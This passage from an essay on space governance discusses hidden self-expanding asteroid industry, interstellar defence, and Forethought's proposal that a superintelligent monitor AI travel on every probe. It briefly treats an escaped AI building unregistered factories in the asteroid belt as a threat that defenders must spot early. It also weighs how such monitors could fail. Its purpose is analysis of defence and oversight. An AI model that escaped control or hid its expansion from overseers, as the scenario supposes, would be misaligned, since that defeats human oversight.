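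Stone worries that one company or country might use asteroids to build a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, before anyone could object. He gives several reasons to doubt that others would notice. The builder could pass for an ordinary mining business for years. Its collectors might be only millimeters thick, and telescopes on Earth would hardly see them edge-on, since even asteroids hundreds of meters across are hard to find. The builder could also work on the far side of the Sun. If someone did spot the collectors, the builder could say they were there to power the mine.

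Waiting would be expensive because the builder uses the swarm's energy to expand it. In Stone's model, the builder has 80 times its original collector area after four years and 150 times after five. A rival who noticed after four years would have to spend $40 billion to match a project that began with $500 million. Stone also cites an earlier study of swarm construction, in which machines mine 99 percent of the material in the last 4 of 31 years.

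Stone gives only about a 20 percent chance that anyone could hide such a project, and even then not for long. One of his readers objected that closing the gap between today's space industry and self-replicating factories would take a joint effort larger than the Apollo program, which would be hard to hide. The slow start also helps the defenders, because if the first 27 of the 31 years produce only 1 percent of the material, they have decades to find the project while it is small.

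More importantly, $40 billion is the cost of catching up with the builder. A restrained civilization doesn't want its own swarm and only needs to break the builder's, which should cost much less if thin collectors are as fragile as the LessWrong reader thought.

The blind spot behind the Sun is also easy to remove. By 2011, NASA's two STEREO spacecraft had drifted far enough apart along Earth's orbit to observe the whole surface of the Sun at once. Telescopes in similar positions could watch asteroids that the Sun blocks from Earth's view. Watching an uninhabited asteroid requires nobody's consent, just as no state has to approve a satellite in the geostationary belt.

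Inspecting or destroying somebody's mine is different. A government with weapons that can reach any asteroid could wreck its competitors' mines as easily as a hostile AI's factory, which gives those competitors a reason to want such weapons too. An agreement made in advance would help. Forethought suggests that countries could ban certain uses of space resources or require joint approval for them, perhaps only once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. If the agreement also let members inspect one another's sites, most inspections would be consented reach. An escaped AI wouldn't sign, but any unregistered factory would then be suspicious.

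Within the solar system, early interception could probably replace settlement as a defense. Defenders would still have to act far from home, and they would have to act on suspicion, because a factory might be too big to stop by the time they were sure of its purpose.

### Whether distance favors the defender

Many writers expect defense to be much easier between stars and galaxies. Rob Wiblin, of the career advice group 80,000 Hours, describes AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two civilizations that each control a galaxy, 2.5 million light-years apart. A laser gives no warning, because nothing travels faster than its light. But the attacker has to aim using light that left the target 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam can hit a star or a planet, whose path is predictable, but not a habitat that has been changing course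 at random.

Missiles can steer as they approach, but a defender who saw the launch of one traveling at 90 percent of the speed of light would have up to 250,000 years of warning. The defender only has to push the missile slightly off course. An invasion fleet has to slow down before it arrives, and its engines would be visible for thousands of years.

This is reassuring for a civilization spread over countless moving habitats, but not for one that lives on a single planet. Wiblin calls such a civilization maximally vulnerable because anyone can predict its planet's orbit billions of years ahead. He suggests scattering backups of civilization in random orbits around the Sun. A restrained civilization could do this without claiming another star, because the backups would protect people by being hard to find and wouldn't require control of the space around them.

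The analysis also doesn't help much against the escaped AI in the LessWrong post. Most of the defender's advantage comes from the attacker's information being out of date, but light travels from the asteroid belt to Earth in well under an hour. Earth and a giant laser are both easy to hit at that range, so each side has a strong reason to shoot first. The essay *Colder Wars* argues that this is true of space in general, that fear of retaliation won't keep the peace there, and that preemptive strikes are almost certain.

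The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that anyone knows whether space warfare favors the defender. In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, he said people often tell him they are confident that it does, and he asked his audience to suppose that it doesn't. In that case, a peaceful civilization might have to match its neighbors' weapons indefinitely.

### Competing with those who only want to grow

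Carlsmith asks whether good values can survive competition. An optimistic answer is that a civilization with good values can copy whatever its rivals do to gain resources, and differ only in how it eventually uses them. He calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and thinks it may well be false.

His main counterexample is a rival that wants only to grow and consume, which he calls a locust. It might burn up most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. A rival that wanted the galaxy for some other purpose wouldn't do this. Ordinary rivals could agree to stop a wasteful race because they all lose by it, but a locust wouldn't, because it wants the consumption that the others consider wasteful.

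Some of Carlsmith's other examples closely fit a restrained civilization. Agents who refuse to lie or steal may lose to those who don't. People who have to protect fragile human bodies have a weakness that machines lack. Those who stop to reflect may fall behind those who never ask whether they are making a mistake, and a civilization that plans a long reflection before settling the stars would run this risk.

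If neither copying the rival nor bargaining with it works, the remaining option is to prevent such rivals from arising or growing strong. Carlsmith says this could involve forbidding anyone to create agents with these values, and enforcing limits on space settlement, reproduction, technology and military power. He finds this frightening, and compares it to the Greek god Cronus eating his children so that they could not overthrow him. The people in charge might turn out to be tyrants, or might stop anything new from happening. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of such control, at least over locusts.

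An audience member asked Carlsmith what would happen if a civilization that had restrained its own ambitions met aliens that had not. He accepted that it would lose or be drawn into an arms race, but he guesses that life is so rare that no aliens are within reach. If he is right, any expanding rival would come from Earth and should be dealt with before it leaves.

### A monitor on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes how that might work. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, to enforce a short list of rules wherever the probe settled. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "night-watchman state", which only protects people from violence and theft and enforces contracts. An earlier post, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, proposed a similar AI to keep the peace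 on Earth and block early claims to space. Forethought takes the idea of putting one on every probe from a brief mention in a supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, but notes that others had the idea earlier.

The rules have to travel with the settlers because nobody could enforce them from a distance. If one civilization seized a galaxy, its neighbors might not hear of it for millions of years, and each would prefer to leave the burden of punishing it to somebody else. Forethought notes that past empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took from England to Australia, but a message to the nearest star takes 17 times as long.

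Forethought argues against leaving settlers alone, even if defense is easy in space, because a single badly behaved system could do three kinds of harm that its neighbors' defenses wouldn't stop.

| Harm | Why defended borders don't stop it | Danger to a civilization that stays home |
|---|---|---|
| A race in which settlers waste resources to expand faster | The waste happens in places nobody has claimed yet | Indirect: it may end up surrounded by much stronger neighbors |
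| A physical disaster that spreads across the galaxy | Nothing can block it | Direct |
| Suffering on an enormous scale | It happens behind the offender's own defenses | None, though the civilization may feel obliged to act |

For a civilization that only wants to be safe, the second row matters most. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Stone, 2025) lists several possible disasters of this kind. The best known is vacuum decay, in which empty space turns out not to be in its most stable state and someone tips it into another. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Protection at home would be useless, and there would be no warning, because the light that revealed the disaster would arrive with it.

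Settling more systems gives more people the chance to cause a disaster that could destroy a galactic civilization. If each system has a one-in-a-million chance of ever causing one, a billion systems are almost certain to include one that does, provided physics allows it. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that anyone could ever trigger vacuum decay on purpose. If no one could, the number of settled systems makes no difference to this risk. In *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), Stone writes that his own probability that any such disaster is possible ranges from 20 to 70 percent, depending on the day. He adds that advanced civilizations might come to agree on what matters, in which case few would take the risk.

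The nightwatchman would have to stay stronger than anyone else in its system. It would watch heavy industry and the creation of new AIs, check how people used computing power, and stop anything on the forbidden list. No probe could leave for another star without carrying a copy of the nightwatchman. People in different systems could ask it to enforce contracts between them, and it might collect taxes for shared projects. It would accept changes to its rules from a legitimate authority, such as a vote of everyone.

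The monitor would have to be extremely reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, over all civilizations and the whole future, to be far below one. With 100 billion settled systems, keeping that number to 0.01 requires each monitor to have at most a one-in-10-trillion chance of ever failing.

The monitors also have to be sent first. Slow probes that can't copy themselves could leave without one, but a monitor sent after a fast probe might never catch up, or might arrive to find a system already strong enough to defeat it. A civilization that waits to see how the settlers behave would therefore lose the option of monitoring them as soon as the first capable probe left.

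### What the proposal's authors worry about

Forethought raises serious objections to its own idea. Bad rules could last forever. Rules that are too broad or too hard to change could halt moral progress, and someone will get around rules that are too narrow or too easy to change.

Identical monitors could also share a flaw, and since each is the strongest power in its system, that flaw could ruin every settlement. Using different designs would avoid this, but it raises the chance that at least one is faulty. If each design has a 1 percent chance of a hidden flaw, the chance that at least one of ten independent designs is flawed is almost 10 percent. Variety helps if a failure harms only the systems that use the faulty design, but it increases the risk from vacuum decay, because a single failure is enough to destroy everyone.

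The monitoring would also be extensive, and some people would find life under it less worth having. Forethought suggests that the monitors could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe has carried galaxies too far apart to affect each other, though this would leave nobody to prevent mass suffering. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that a monitor would enforce only the narrow rules. No one can give such guarantees for any AI today.

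A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* on the EA Forum proposed learning from experience first. People would increase their resources tenfold, see what went wrong, and then repeat the process, all within the solar system. This would reveal some failures while messages still took hours instead of centuries, but not failures that appear only at great distances.

### Restraint or universal government?

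Jack Clark (2026) called the nightwatchman a "solar system-wide moral governor" in *Import AI 472*, his newsletter on AI research, and equated it with an eternal government. The description is fair because the nightwatchman would exercise control, the highest level of reach, in every settled system. It would have few rules, but nobody there could overrule it.

Consent to the monitor would also weaken over time. The first settlers could accept it as a condition of leaving, but their descendants would be born under it, each with perhaps one vote among trillions on whether to change its rules. People on Earth are also born under constitutions they never agreed to, but they can emigrate or rebel, and the monitor would prevent both. One argument in its favor is that it would not conquer anyone, because it would arrive before anyone lived there.

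Stone has considered looser arrangements, such as an agreement among civilizations to limit how much each of them owns and to join forces against any that takes more. He thinks that among billions of civilizations, some would break the agreement. A powerful enforcer could hold them to it, but he sees a deep conflict between such an enforcer and free will. He also discusses monitoring equipment built into every civilization's infrastructure, which would raise an alarm and leave the use of force to others. That would be a much milder form of control, but an alarm is little use when help is years away or the disaster spreads at the speed of light.

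A civilization that wanted to hold back could more simply let no self-replicating probe leave. It could enforce this at its own launch sites and in its own solar system, without ruling anyone elsewhere. Stone dismisses staying home forever because it would give up nearly everything the universe has to offer. That objection is strong against a permanent ban but much weaker against a delay, and Forethought itself thinks it might be wise to postpone expansion until people know which dangers are real. A delay would still require an authority able to stop every launch by every country and company in the solar system, so a state that wanted one would need the others to agree, or the power to stop them.
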